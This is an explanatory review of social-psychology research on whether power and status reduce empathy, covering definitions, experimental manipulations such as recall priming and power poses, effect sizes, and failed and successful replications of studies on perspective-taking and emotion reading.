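# Power, status and the decline of empathy

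## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In everyday use, empathy means both understanding what other people feel and responding with feelings of one's own. Social psychologists have proposed that power weakens empathy, so that someone who controls what others want or need pays them less attention and comes to care less about what they go through. Tobore (2023) makes a strong version of this claim in *On power and its corrupting effects*, which argues that power lowers compassion, makes people worse at reading emotional expressions, and dampens the brain activity that normally accompanies watching another person act.

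However, other researchers have repeated several of the experiments without finding the effect. In related research on social class, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) pools 471 studies with 2.34 million participants and finds that people from higher classes were slightly more helpful than people from lower ones.

Part of the confusion comes from treating several claims as one. Under a single heading on empathy and compassion, Tobore sets results about concern, emotion recognition, brain activity and the behaviour of richer people. It is easier to see what each result supports if the claim is laid out as a chain:

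1. A person gains power over others.
2. The person pays less attention to them.
3. The person mirrors them less (the observer's own brain and body reproduce less of what the others do or feel) and understands them less well.
4. The person feels less for them.
5. The person helps them less.

Any of these links can fail on its own. A manager who hardly glances at her staff may still judge their moods correctly because of long practice. Someone who shares another's distress may walk away to escape it, a possibility that *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* raises in its survey of earlier work. And people help without feeling much, out of duty or because they can easily afford to. In the analysis that Wu describes, higher class was more strongly associated with costly acts of help than with the intention to help. The researchers interpreted this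 as a difference in means more than in goodwill. So even a well-established finding that powerful people have a weaker brain response would not by itself show whether they give less to charity.

### Power, status, class and the feeling of power

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. The resources can be punishments as well as rewards. Control is asymmetric when one side controls more of what the other side values than vice versa. What counts as valuable depends on the people involved, so a manager who picks the team for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to be on it. Her power over them shrinks if they can get the same thing from someone else, but she has it whether or not she uses it. Magee and Galinsky leave influence out of the definition because power may or may not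 produce it, and including it would settle that question in advance.

Status is the respect and esteem that a person receives from others. It differs from power, which depends on what a person controls, such as a budget. The two often occur together, because people give budgets to colleagues they respect and sometimes respect a colleague for controlling one.

Social class is a person's standing in society, judged by income, education and occupation or by where they rank themselves. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) describe it in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* as a relative position that results from unequal access to economic, cultural and social resources.

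A person can have a lot of one of these and little of another. A border guard on modest pay has power over a traveller because he decides whether she gets through, but she may have no respect for him at all. A nurse whose whole ward trusts her judgement has high status, though she sets no rota and controls no budget. She does have power over a patient who is waiting for pain relief, which shows that power belongs to a particular relation and not to a person in general. An heir who lives on a family trust that other people manage ranks high on income and perhaps on education, but he may employ nobody, decide nothing for anyone and have little respect from his neighbours.

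The fourth term, sense of power, means how powerful a person feels. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire called the Personal Sense of Power Scale. *It's All About Power*, which tests a German version of the scale, describes sense of power as the perception of one's ability to influence others. The border guard may score low on such a scale if his supervisor bullies him, and the heir may score high with little reason. The distinction matters because many experiments change only the feeling, and only for a few minutes. *Redefining power in social psychology* lists this reliance on brief laboratory manipulations among the limits of the standard approach. The terms also overlap in practice. Batruch and colleagues include sense of power, along with income and education, among nine common measures of social class, so a result described as being about class can actually be about feeling powerful.

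Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) varied power and status separately in *The destructive nature of power without status*. They told 213 undergraduates that each would work with an unseen fellow student in a fictitious consulting firm. They gave some the role of "Idea Producer" and told them that other students admired it. They gave the others the role of "Worker", which involved checking for typos, and told them that other students looked down on it. Every participant then chose tasks that the partner had to complete to enter a draw for $50. In the high-power condition the partner had no control in return, while in the low-power condition the partner could remove the participant's name from the draw.

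The list held five demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. Participants with power but a despised role picked 1.12 of them on average, while those with power and an admired role picked 0.67. The powerful and admired participants did not differ reliably from those with little power. On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that power alone made anyone cruel. An experiment that gives people a powerful role without checking how much respect comes with it cannot separate the effects of power and respect. But this is a single experiment with students, and the key result, that the effect of status depended on power, was not statistically strong.

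### Four responses to another person

Psychologists disagree about what "empathy" should cover. Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, would reserve the word for sharing another person's emotion. Malbois and Hurst-Majno (2022), in *Empathy is not so perfect!*, prefer a broad term covering all the component processes, partly because they think researchers on medical empathy kept adding whatever seemed good for patients to the definition. Keeping the components separate matters more than which of them the word covers.

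Take the border guard again, facing a traveller whose hands shake as she gives him her passport.

Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. The guard does this when he infers that she is afraid of missing her father's funeral. He may be wrong, and psychologists call the accuracy of such judgments about thoughts and feelings empathic accuracy. Malbois and Hurst-Majno warn that people are worse at this than they believe, partly because they imagine themselves in the situation and attribute their own imagined reaction to someone with a different history.

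Sharing another person's state means feeling something like what she feels while knowing that the feeling started with her. For example, the guard's own stomach tightens. If he became nervous without noticing where the feeling came from, psychologists would call it emotional contagion, such as when one anxious patient unsettles a whole waiting room.

Empathic concern, or compassion, is feeling for someone in need and wanting their situation to improve. It need not match the other person's emotion, since someone can feel sorry for a frightened person without being frightened. Malbois and Hurst-Majno, following the psychologist Daniel Batson, say it requires seeing that the person is in need and valuing that person.

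Prosocial behaviour is what he then does for her benefit, such as moving her to the front of the queue.

Now suppose the guard reads her fear exactly right and uses it to ask for a bribe. He takes her perspective very well but has no concern for her. Stietz and colleagues likewise note that people take another's perspective both to help them and to manipulate them.

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence that perspective-taking and concern can occur separately. The study compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning antisocial behaviour together with callous and unemotional traits, 21 had a diagnosis on the autism spectrum, and the rest had conduct problems only or none of these. In one test of perspective-taking, the boys heard a story in which a boy hides chocolate while a girl secretly watches him through a window.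 They had to say where he thinks she will look for it, which requires keeping track of his mistaken belief about her belief. To measure concern, the study asked the boys to imagine acting aggressively towards another boy and to rate how much they would care about the consequences, including making him feel bad.

The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims than the comparison boys did, but their perspective-taking scores did not differ significantly. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what others think but reported ordinary concern for victims. The groups were small, so a nonsignificant difference does not show that two groups are equal, and the concern scores are self-reported. Still, the opposite patterns are hard to explain if understanding and caring are one ability. The boys were not selected for having power, so the result shows that the two components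 can separate, but not whether power separates them.

In daily life, sharing another person's emotion, taking their perspective and feeling compassion for them mostly occur together. In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, participants reported all three in 75% of their episodes of empathy, and just one of the three in 5%. The 5% figure probably understates how often the components occur separately, because someone who coolly works out a rival's weak spot is unlikely to report that as empathy. Still, the overlap suggests that if power weakened one component in ordinary life, the others might well weaken too.

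A further distinction, between lacking the ability to respond and having it but not using it, applies to all of these. In *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, noticing an opportunity to empathize comes first, and deciding whether to do so comes after. Stietz and colleagues cite experiments in which narcissistic people felt ordinary levels of empathy when told to put themselves in a sufferer's place. Brain scans of psychopathic people showed a similar pattern, with a near-normal response to others' pain when they tried to empathize and a weaker one when nobody asked them to. If power works the same way, a powerful person who seems not to notice others has stopped paying attention to them and could start again.

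### Vulnerability and dependence

One explanation for the claimed decline is that powerful people have less to fear from others and so less reason to attend to them. Testing it requires distinguishing power from status, which are easy to confuse.

Vulnerability is being open to harm or loss that one cannot fully prevent. Dependence is needing something that another person controls. A farmer is vulnerable to hail, which no one controls. The traveller at the border depends on the guard because he controls what she needs tonight. Her dependence makes her vulnerable to him in particular, but she would still be vulnerable to illness and grief if she never met another official.

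Under Magee and Galinsky's definition of power, the weaker party needs the stronger one more than the reverse. Giving someone power over a partner therefore makes them less dependent on that partner, but not necessarily less vulnerable overall. A minister, for example, can still fall ill or lose office. Tobore cites work in which powerholders who stood to lose their position showed low output from the heart and high resistance in the blood vessels, a cardiovascular pattern associated with feeling threatened.

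*A two-factor scale of perceived power* draws a related distinction between social power, which is control over other people's outcomes, and personal power, which is control over one's own. Personal power is closer to the opposite of dependence. A hermit who grows his own food has a fair amount of it but no social power.

In the experiment by Fast and colleagues, participants in both power conditions could make their partners perform tasks. The conditions differed in whether the partner could retaliate by removing the participant from a draw for $50. The researchers could change how much each student depended on one stranger for a chance at the money, but not the students' exposure to other harms.

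This gap matters for the second half of the subject, a proposal to build machines whose concern for people rests on the machines' own vulnerability. The question is whether that concern would last as the machines became harder to harm. The human experiments mostly change people's power, or only their feeling of power. They are relevant to the machines only to the extent that the effect in people comes from being less vulnerable, rather than from something else that accompanies power.

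### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

An effect size measures how large a difference is, which statistical significance does not. The usual measure for comparing averages is *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups typically vary. In the experiment by Fast and colleagues, the means of the two high-power groups differed by 0.45 demeaning tasks (1.12 minus 0.67), and the standard deviation was about 1.19, so *d* was about 0.38. In data with a bell-shaped spread, this would put the average member of the higher group above roughly 65% of the lower group. By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

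For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use an odds ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 people with little power stop to help a stranger, and 25 of 100 people with a lot of power do. The odds of helping are 50 to 50, or 1, in the first group and 25 to 75, or one third, in the second. The odds ratio is therefore 3, although the first group is only twice as likely to help. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Studies of class often report a correlation, *r*, instead. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Batruch and colleagues count a correlation of 0.10 as small and 0.20 as medium.

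Every such number is an estimate from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around that estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the range the same way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the *d* of 0.38, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.75, assuming the 113 people were split roughly equally between the two groups. The data are about as compatible with a negligible effect as with a fairly large one, and a single study of this size cannot give a much narrower interval.

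That is why replications matter so much. A direct replication follows the original study's method as closely as possible. Batruch and colleagues used procedures and analyses from 22 published studies on class with 33,536 people. They asked the original authors to check the plan, but moved laboratory studies online. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by another method. For example, if the first researchers asked people to remember being in charge, the next ones might put them in charge of a partner's pay. A successful conceptual replication supports the idea but leaves open whether the first result was sound, and defenders of the idea can blame a failure on the new method.

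How to interpret a failed or successful replication depends on its sample size. The original class studies that Batruch and colleagues repeated had a median of 215 participants and, on average, a 42% chance of detecting a small effect that existed. A failed replication of that size is weak evidence against an effect. Batruch and colleagues counted a replication as successful if the effect went in the original direction and was statistically significant, but they point out that with tens of thousands of participants, an effect too small to matter can meet those criteria.

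## How experiments make people feel powerful, and whether it works

Comparing managers with their staff cannot show whether power changes people, because the two groups may have differed before anyone became a manager. In *Interpersonal Power*, a critical review of the field, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) point out that if corrupt people are the ones who seek power, finding corrupt managers does not show that power corrupted them. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random. But researchers cannot give randomly chosen people years of real power, so most experiments make participants feel powerful for a few minutes instead.

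### Writing about a time of having power

Researchers usually try to make people feel powerful through recall priming. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical version. The high-power group wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and the low-power group wrote about a time when someone had power over them or they lacked power. The instructions defined power as evaluating another person or controlling whether that person gets something they want. Participants described what happened and how they felt in at least 300 characters, then answered the study's main questions. Some studies add a neutral group, who write about something ordinary such as their last trip to the grocery store.

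Two well-known studies of power and empathy used this task. In one, people drew a letter E on their own foreheads, and the other used brain stimulation. The task needs no partner or laboratory, which helps to explain its popularity. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 399 experiments up to 2015, in which 54% of the power manipulations used priming of some kind.

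The theory is that the memory brings back the state of mind that went with it. But someone who has just written about a bullying boss may also be in a worse mood than someone who has written about buying groceries, and the mood could affect how they treat the next person. The memories also differ between participants. One may recall sacking an employee and another looking after a younger cousin. Some participants have no usable memory. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* examines a similar method, in which people recall having or lacking control. Of 662 answers, 35 were unusable. The researchers had dropped the words "any" and "complete" from the instructions because many people in an earlier study said that nobody ever has complete control or none.

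The effect of recalling power also depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. In an experiment with 97 people, Lammers and colleagues found that those who recalled having power felt more confident than those who recalled lacking it, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.17 points among people who found the memory unusually easy to retrieve, and there was no gap among those who found it unusually hard. This may be because people who struggle to remember having power conclude that they don't have much. In another experiment, the researchers made recall harder by asking for eight memories instead of two, and reported that this also weakened the effect.

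They suggest that one reason replications fail is that some samples find the task harder than others. This is a reasonable defence, but it also weakens the case for using the method. In another of their experiments, participants said how quickly they would obey a landlord who asked them to move out, and in a third, how acceptable it was to speed when late for an appointment. Neither experiment found a reliable effect of power at average ease of recall, although participants on average rated the task between 5 and 5.5 on a scale where 7 meant very easy. If recall priming can fail with people who find it fairly easy, researchers cannot count on it with an ordinary sample.

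Participants may also guess what the study is about. The prompt in *Power shapes power construal* makes the topic fairly obvious by asking people to recall a moment when they "had some kind of social power". A participant who believes that powerful people are bold or selfish may then answer accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. Many participants have also seen the task before; a quarter of those who did recall priming for Khademi and colleagues said they had. Rinderknecht (2019) reports in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, widely dislike the task.

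### Giving someone control over another person

In many experiments that assign people roles, the "manager" only acts the part and their decisions affect nobody. Khademi and colleagues designed a version with real control. They put people in groups of seven. One person, the allocator, divided five lottery tickets among five receivers in any way they liked, and the seventh person, the observer, watched. Each ticket gave a 1 in 10 chance of winning a dollar. The allocator could not keep any tickets and earned the same $3 as the observer. The instructions never mentioned power.

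The main experiment had 1,633 participants. It compared allocators with observers, and people who recalled having power with people who recalled lacking it. Half the participants also had to say how powerful they felt immediately afterwards, which is how researchers usually check that a manipulation has worked. At the end, everyone tried to pick the relation under study from 18 options and to say which way it ran. The hypothesis was that power makes people take more risks. These are the shares who got it right:

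| Method | Without a question about felt power | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket allocation | 7% | 32% |
| Recall priming | 33% | 46% |

The figures are probably too high, because a multiple-choice question with a small bonus makes people think harder about the hypothesis. When Khademi and colleagues simply asked what the study was about, between 0.5% and 12% of people mentioned power or risk. Still, people could guess the hypothesis much more easily when an experiment used recall priming or included a question about how powerful they felt.

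Power raised participants' ratings of their own willingness to take risks by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. It had no reliable effect in two tasks where taking risks affected their pay: pumping up a virtual balloon that could burst, and choosing between a lottery and a sure sum. Demand effects would produce this pattern, since participants could call themselves risk-takers without putting any pay at risk. Khademi and colleagues also predicted that power would have a larger effect in the conditions where the hypothesis was easiest to guess, but the differences between conditions were not significant. The experiment shows that recall priming gives many participants a good idea of what the researcher expects, but not that their guesses caused the small effect.

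Roles can also change more than power. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, asked people to imagine either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. In a pilot test with 57 people, those who did the choosing felt much more powerful (*d* of about 1.25). They also imagined having a better home and being in less of a hurry, and either could explain later differences between the groups. But the scenario did change how powerful people felt, unlike the scrambled-sentence task that Körner and colleagues tried first, which left the high-power group feeling no more powerful than the low-power group (4.46 against 4.57).

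### Questionnaires and power poses

A questionnaire on sense of power measures the feeling without changing it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If people who feel powerful pay less attention to their colleagues, the feeling may have made them inattentive, or a brash temperament may have produced both. Questionnaires can also combine different feelings. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* argues that earlier experiments often confused social power, which is power over other people, with personal power, which is power over one's own life. A manager who has recently retired, for example, may have lost social power but gained personal power.

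Expansive body postures, or power poses, became the most famous method. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported in 2010 that people who held an open, expansive posture for a few minutes took more risks and had more testosterone. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 and found that the poses led people to say they felt more powerful but didn't change their risk-taking or hormones. Carney, Cuddy and Yap responded with a review that discussed differences between the studies. Katie Garrison and Brandon Schmeichel describe the replication and the response in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

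Garrison, Tang and Schmeichel (2016), *Embodying Power*, then ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their methods and predictions before collecting data. In it, 305 people held an expansive or a hunched posture while looking straight ahead or at the floor. The sample was large enough to detect effects half the size of the original ones on risk-taking and felt power. Expansive postures increased neither, and people who held them felt slightly less powerful than those who hunched, perhaps because some felt silly standing in a laboratory with their arms out. Researchers can't use a pose to study the effects of feeling powerful if it doesn't make people feel powerful.

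### The missing control group

Suppose three groups look at photographs of 24 faces and name the emotion in each. People who have just recalled having power get 18 right, as do people who recalled a trip to the shops. People who recalled being in someone else's power get 21. A researcher who tested only the high-power and low-power groups would find a gap of three faces and might conclude that power makes people worse at reading emotions. In this example, power had no effect, and feeling powerless made people more accurate. The researcher's conclusion would be right if the shopping group had scored 21 instead, though the gap between the other two groups would be the same.

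Either version could fit the idea that people pay attention to those they depend on. But only a neutral-group score of 21 would be evidence that gaining power lowers a person's score.

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, examined which groups researchers compared in 399 studies from 153 articles available by February 2015. Of the studies, 257 (64.4%) compared only high power with low power, and just 68 (17.0%) had high-power, low-power and control groups. The other 74 compared a single power group with a control group, and in 71 of them it was the high-power group. Among the high-low studies that discussed their results individually, 52.5% credited the effect to high power and 6.2% to low power, although without a control group they could not tell which was responsible.

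A high-low comparison can also miss an effect. In two experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people with low power took less action than people with high power, but both groups objectified others (treated them as means to an end) to the same extent. They theorize that any unequal relationship makes people think about what they can get out of it. If so, bosses and subordinates would both objectify others more than equals do, but comparing the two groups with each other would not reveal this.

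In a pretest by Khademi and colleagues with 292 people, those who recalled having power rated their current feeling of power at 5.16 out of 7, compared with 3.94 for those who recalled a neutral memory and 2.56 for those who recalled being in someone else's power. Slightly more than half of the gap between the high- and low-power groups therefore came from the low-power group feeling less powerful than the neutral group.

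Adding a control group does not always solve the problem, because the group may not be neutral. In the ticket experiment, the allocators rated their power at 5.38 and the receivers at 2.88, but the observers, who were supposed to fall in between, rated theirs at 2.71. Khademi and colleagues suggest that the observers felt left out, or disliked a division of the tickets that they could not change. A study that compared allocators with these observers would in effect still be comparing high power with low power.

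### Replications on golf, self-control and stereotyping

Several groups have repeated power experiments that measured outcomes unrelated to empathy. These replications are useful here because they test the same manipulations that empathy studies use.

Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people who recalled having power did better than a control group at golf putting (*d* = 0.71) and darts (*d* = 0.73). Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 students. The power group sank an average of 4.25 of 8 putts and the control group 4.05. When another 70 students putted from twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across these experiments and online tests in which people traced a drawing in a mirror, with 603 participants in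 all, *d* was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.22). Adding the original data raised the estimate to 0.19 (0.001 to 0.38). These results are consistent with a modest benefit but give little reason to expect one as large as first reported.

The participants had followed the instructions. In the experiment with 73 students, independent raters scored the essays for how much power the writer had, on a scale from 1 to 8, and gave the power group 5.43 and the control group 1.25. But when the students rated how far they had been in charge of the situation they described, the groups barely differed (3.53 against 3.27 out of 5). The control group, who wrote about an ordinary conversation from the day before, apparently remembered being almost as much in charge as the power group. An essay can therefore score high for power even if its writer didn't feel very powerful.

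Theories of power differ on whether feeling powerful weakens or strengthens people's control over their impulses. Heller and Ullrich tried to test this in a preregistered study, *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017), but the recall task also failed there, so the experiment could not show which theories were right. In a related 2018 commentary, Zhang and Smith questioned Joshi and Fast's report that power reduces temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it.

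In 2009, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel tested 113 people and reported that social and personal power had opposite effects on stereotyping. They also reported that both kinds of power made people readier to pursue what they wanted, which psychologists call behavioural approach. Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment with 295 people in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019). Social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but neither differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller. The replication did not find the effects on behavioural approach.

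The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power*, an invited commentary, that the results largely supported them. They blamed the weaker stereotyping result on an unreliable measure and the missing approach effects on changed instructions, and noted that the data still allowed for medium-sized effects. Those are fair points about a sample of 295. They also counted as a success the finding that social and personal power again produced similar levels of behavioural approach. This is less persuasive, because two manipulations that do nothing would also produce similar levels.

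### What a failed priming experiment says about real power

A large study might find that recall priming has no effect on how kindly people treat a stranger. How much we can learn from it about a hospital department head who has decided her staff's hours and promotions for fifteen years depends first on whether the priming worked. If participants felt no more powerful after writing their essays, the study provides almost no evidence about power of any kind. If they felt more powerful and were just as kind, it is good evidence that a brief feeling of power does not make people much less kind.

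The department head, though, has actual power as well as the feeling of it. Her staff need her approval, some of them flatter her, and she has had years to get used to it. Körner and colleagues note that researchers commonly apply findings about felt power to people who hold real power, partly because the feeling and the position usually go together. But the feeling and the position can still have different effects.

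Anyone who dismisses a failed priming study because writing an essay is nothing like running a department must discount successful ones for the same reason, including those that newspapers and textbooks use to explain how presidents and chief executives behave.

Ticket allocation comes closer to real power because the allocator controls something that others want, but the stake is only a 1 in 10 chance of a dollar. The receivers could do nothing to the allocators, whose pay was fixed, so having power made the allocators no safer than the observers. Even if an experiment like this finds that power has no effect, people might still respond differently to others once they have less to fear from them.

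## Taking another person's perspective and reading emotions

Much of the case that power makes people worse at understanding others comes from one article, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006). It reported four experiments and a correlational study, and concluded that powerful people are less inclined to understand how others see, think and feel. Researchers who later repeated two of the experiments found no clear effect, and another group found that power makes people better at judging others.

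### What the 2006 studies measured

Galinsky and colleagues tested whether people adopt someone else's viewpoint without prompting by asking participants to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Participants could draw it to read correctly to someone facing them, or to read correctly from their own viewpoint, which made it look backwards to others. Those primed with high power drew the backwards E more often than those primed with low power.

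Two further experiments tested whether people take into account that others don't know what they know. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) describes one of them. Forty-two undergraduates wrote about having power over someone, or about someone having power over them. After two filler tasks, they imagined having a bad evening with a colleague at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. In the scenario, the colleague then e-mailed the friend: "About the restaurant, it was marvelous, just marvelous."

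The participants knew the message was sarcastic, but the friend couldn't know, because nobody had told him about the meal. Participants rated how sincere he would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. If they forgot that he didn't know about the meal, they would expect him to notice the sarcasm and would give low ratings. The high-power group averaged 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84 (*d* = 0.77).

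In the last experiment, participants judged other people's emotional expressions, and those primed with high power were less accurate than a control group. Galinsky and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that power hinders the experience of empathy. That interpretation goes beyond what the task measured, since someone can recognize a frightened face without sharing the fear.

In the correlational study, people who scored higher on measures of power scored lower on perspective-taking, but this does not show that power caused the lower scores.

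Of the four experiments, only the one on emotional expressions compared people who felt powerful with a control group. The other three results could be entirely due to the low-power group being unusually considerate.

### The sarcastic e-mail again, with 2,969 people

Ebersole and colleagues repeated the e-mail experiment as one of ten effects in a large joint project. They tested students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, as well as workers on Mechanical Turk, and asked the original researchers for materials and advice beforehand. Participants who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.75, and those who had written about being in someone else's power gave 3.80. The effect size was *d* = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. This does not overlap with the interval for the original result, which ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

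The original interval was wide because the experiment was small. If its 42 students were split evenly, the difference between the groups had to reach a *d* of about 0.62 to be statistically significant. An experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in ten, and whenever it did, the measured effect would be at least three times too large. A significant result from such a study is therefore a poor estimate of the effect's size, even if the effect exists.

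The high-power groups in the two experiments gave almost identical average ratings, 3.74 and 3.75, while the low-power group's average fell from 4.84 in the original to 3.80 in the replication. If about 3.8 is what people ordinarily answer, then the powerful students in 2006 were no more self-centred than anyone else, and the twenty or so students who had written about lacking power were unusually alert to what the friend didn't know, possibly by chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments drew on different students and neither had a control group, but it gives no support to the idea that feeling powerful lowered anyone's score.

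Inattention does not seem to explain the failure. Although 37.3% of the students failed a difficult attention check, in which the last sentence of a paragraph told them to ignore the question below it, the result for power did not differ reliably between those who passed and those who failed. The same sessions produced a large Stroop effect (*d* = 0.88), which is the delay in naming the colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. People who were clicking at random would not have shown this effect. The result for power also did not depend on whether the e-mail task came early or late in the session, or on how much participants wrote about their experience of power.

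Lammers and colleagues, who include Galinsky himself, attribute some failed replications to participants having trouble retrieving the memories. If that explained the failure here, the effect should have appeared in samples where recall was easy and disappeared in the others. But results varied between the 21 samples no more than expected by chance, and only one sample showed a significant effect in the original direction. The explanation could still hold if recall was about equally difficult in every sample.

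Ebersole and colleagues limit their conclusion to the samples, settings and materials they used, and they do not claim that the original finding was a false positive. The essays may also have failed to make participants feel powerful, a weakness of recall priming in general. Still, the replication shows fairly decisively that asking students to write about having power has at most a tiny effect on how they answer this question.

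### The letter on the forehead

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead experiment in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain, reporting the results in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Of the three samples, only the American online one leaned towards the original result. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), which is compatible with power having no effect.

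The poster's abstract does not specify which drawing the odds ratio of 0.85 refers to. If it refers to the backwards E, people with high power drew that E slightly less often than people with low power, contrary to the 2006 result. If it refers to an E that faces the onlooker, the result is what the 2006 paper would predict. Only one of the three samples leaned the predicted way, so the contrary reading seems a little more likely, though a large American sample could have outweighed the others.

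The two readings lead to similar conclusions. Suppose that 20% of people with little power draw the E backwards. On the reading that favours the original claim, the interval allows for between about 16% and 31% of people with power doing the same. On the other reading, it allows for 12% to 25%. An effect as large as the one first reported for the sarcastic e-mail, an odds ratio of about 4, would put the figure at 50%. The poster's results are hard to reconcile with an effect of that size on either reading. They are compatible with a modest effect, whereas the results of the e-mail replication are not.

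There is also some doubt about whether the task measures perspective-taking. It does record spontaneous behaviour rather than self-reports, and the two possible drawings correspond to two points of view. But nobody needs to read the letter, so a person who draws it backwards has not misunderstood or inconvenienced anyone. Some people may simply draw the letter with the same movement they would use on paper.

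Self-consciousness could also produce the outward-facing E. Someone who has just written about a boss humiliating them may be wondering how they look to the experimenter, and so may draw the letter for an audience. This would be a real effect of lacking power, and it involves imagining another person's view, but the participant is thinking about themselves. Similarly, a nervous job applicant may imagine how the interviewer sees him without realizing that she is tired and wants to go home.

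Even if the task measures visual perspective-taking, that is only a small part of what people mean when they say the powerful lose touch with others. Working out which way a letter faces doesn't require knowing what someone wants or fears. A hospital manager could draw the E backwards to others every time and still know which of her nurses was close to quitting.

### How far the failures reach

The e-mail and forehead experiments used the same method, recall priming, to make people feel powerful. If the replications failed because of the priming, the original positive results are also in doubt. If the priming worked and the replications failed because power doesn't affect these particular judgments, the result for emotional expressions could still be right, since forgetting that a friend lacks some information is a different kind of mistake from misreading a face.

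FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the article's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the replication by Ebersole and colleagues, which it records as failed. They repeated just one of the article's five studies. The failure gives some reason to trust the other four less, since the same team ran all five original studies and published them together. But only a replication that uses faces and includes a control group could show whether feeling powerful makes people worse at reading emotions.

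### Experiments in which power improved accuracy

In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found that people with high power judged others more accurately than people with low power, the opposite of the 2006 result. They defined interpersonal sensitivity as assessing other people correctly, and measured it with a different instrument in each of four studies. In one, 76 people interacted with each other in positions of high or low power. In another, the researchers primed 134 people with words related to high power, low power or neither. In a third, 96 people recalled a situation in which they had felt high or low in power, or served as controls.

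The recall study is especially hard to reconcile with the usual claim because it used much the same kind of manipulation as the 2006 experiments. But the two sets of results may be compatible. Galinsky and colleagues found that people with high power read expressions worse than a control group, while Schmid Mast and colleagues emphasize that they did better than people with low power. Both could be true if, say, the control group read 21 of 24 faces correctly, the high-power group 19 and the low-power group 17. Being on either side of an unequal relationship would then make people less accurate, and being on the weaker side would reduce accuracy more.

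That pattern would be evidence against the theory that people read others well because they depend on them. The theory predicts that the low-power group will do best.

In the remaining study, Schmid Mast and colleagues told 157 people to identify with an egoistic, an empathic or a neutral style of leadership. Powerful people who adopted the empathic style judged others more accurately than those who adopted the egoistic one. So the way someone thinks of a powerful role can affect how accurately they judge others, even within a single experiment. A head teacher who sees the job as looking after her staff may be more attentive to them than one who sees it as a reward for past work. In an article on power in two-person interactions, Schmid Mast similarly argues that power alone may explain little and that the kind of power matters, along with gender and competence.

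A meta-analysis of research on hierarchy and accurate person perception, which included the 2006 and 2009 papers, found that the link between rank and accuracy depended on how researchers defined each. In experiments, putting people in a higher position made them better at remembering what others had said. People with dominant personalities were neither better nor worse at reading cues overall, but those whose dominance was empathic and responsible did better, and those whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive did worse. People of higher social class tended to score better on standard tests.

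In one group of face-to-face studies, however, experimentally placing someone in a higher position made them less accurate at interpreting the other person's cues. The meta-analysis treats this result as doubtful because of problems with the methods. In a live meeting, for example, the boss and the subordinate are judging different people. If the subordinate hides her irritation and the boss shows his, she will seem to be the better judge even if they are equally perceptive. Showing both of them the same recorded faces avoids this problem, but it also removes most of what makes the relationship unequal, since the people on screen have no power over the viewer.

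Outside experiments, the way people gain power can hide an effect of having it. In one study cited in the meta-analysis, business students who were better at judging emotions were more likely to emerge as leaders of their class groups. If people who read others well tend to gain power, managers could be more accurate than their staff on average even if power made each manager slightly less accurate.

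Accuracy also depends on what people are trying to work out. The psychologist Sara Snodgrass found that subordinates were better than bosses at knowing what the other person thought of them, while bosses were better at knowing how the other person saw himself or herself. An employee waiting to hear about a promotion has good reason to monitor her manager's opinion of her, and much less reason to wonder whether he considers himself shy. The finding fits the idea that dependence directs people's attention towards what they need to know, but not the broader claim that people with power understand others less well, because most people would count knowing how others see themselves as understanding them.

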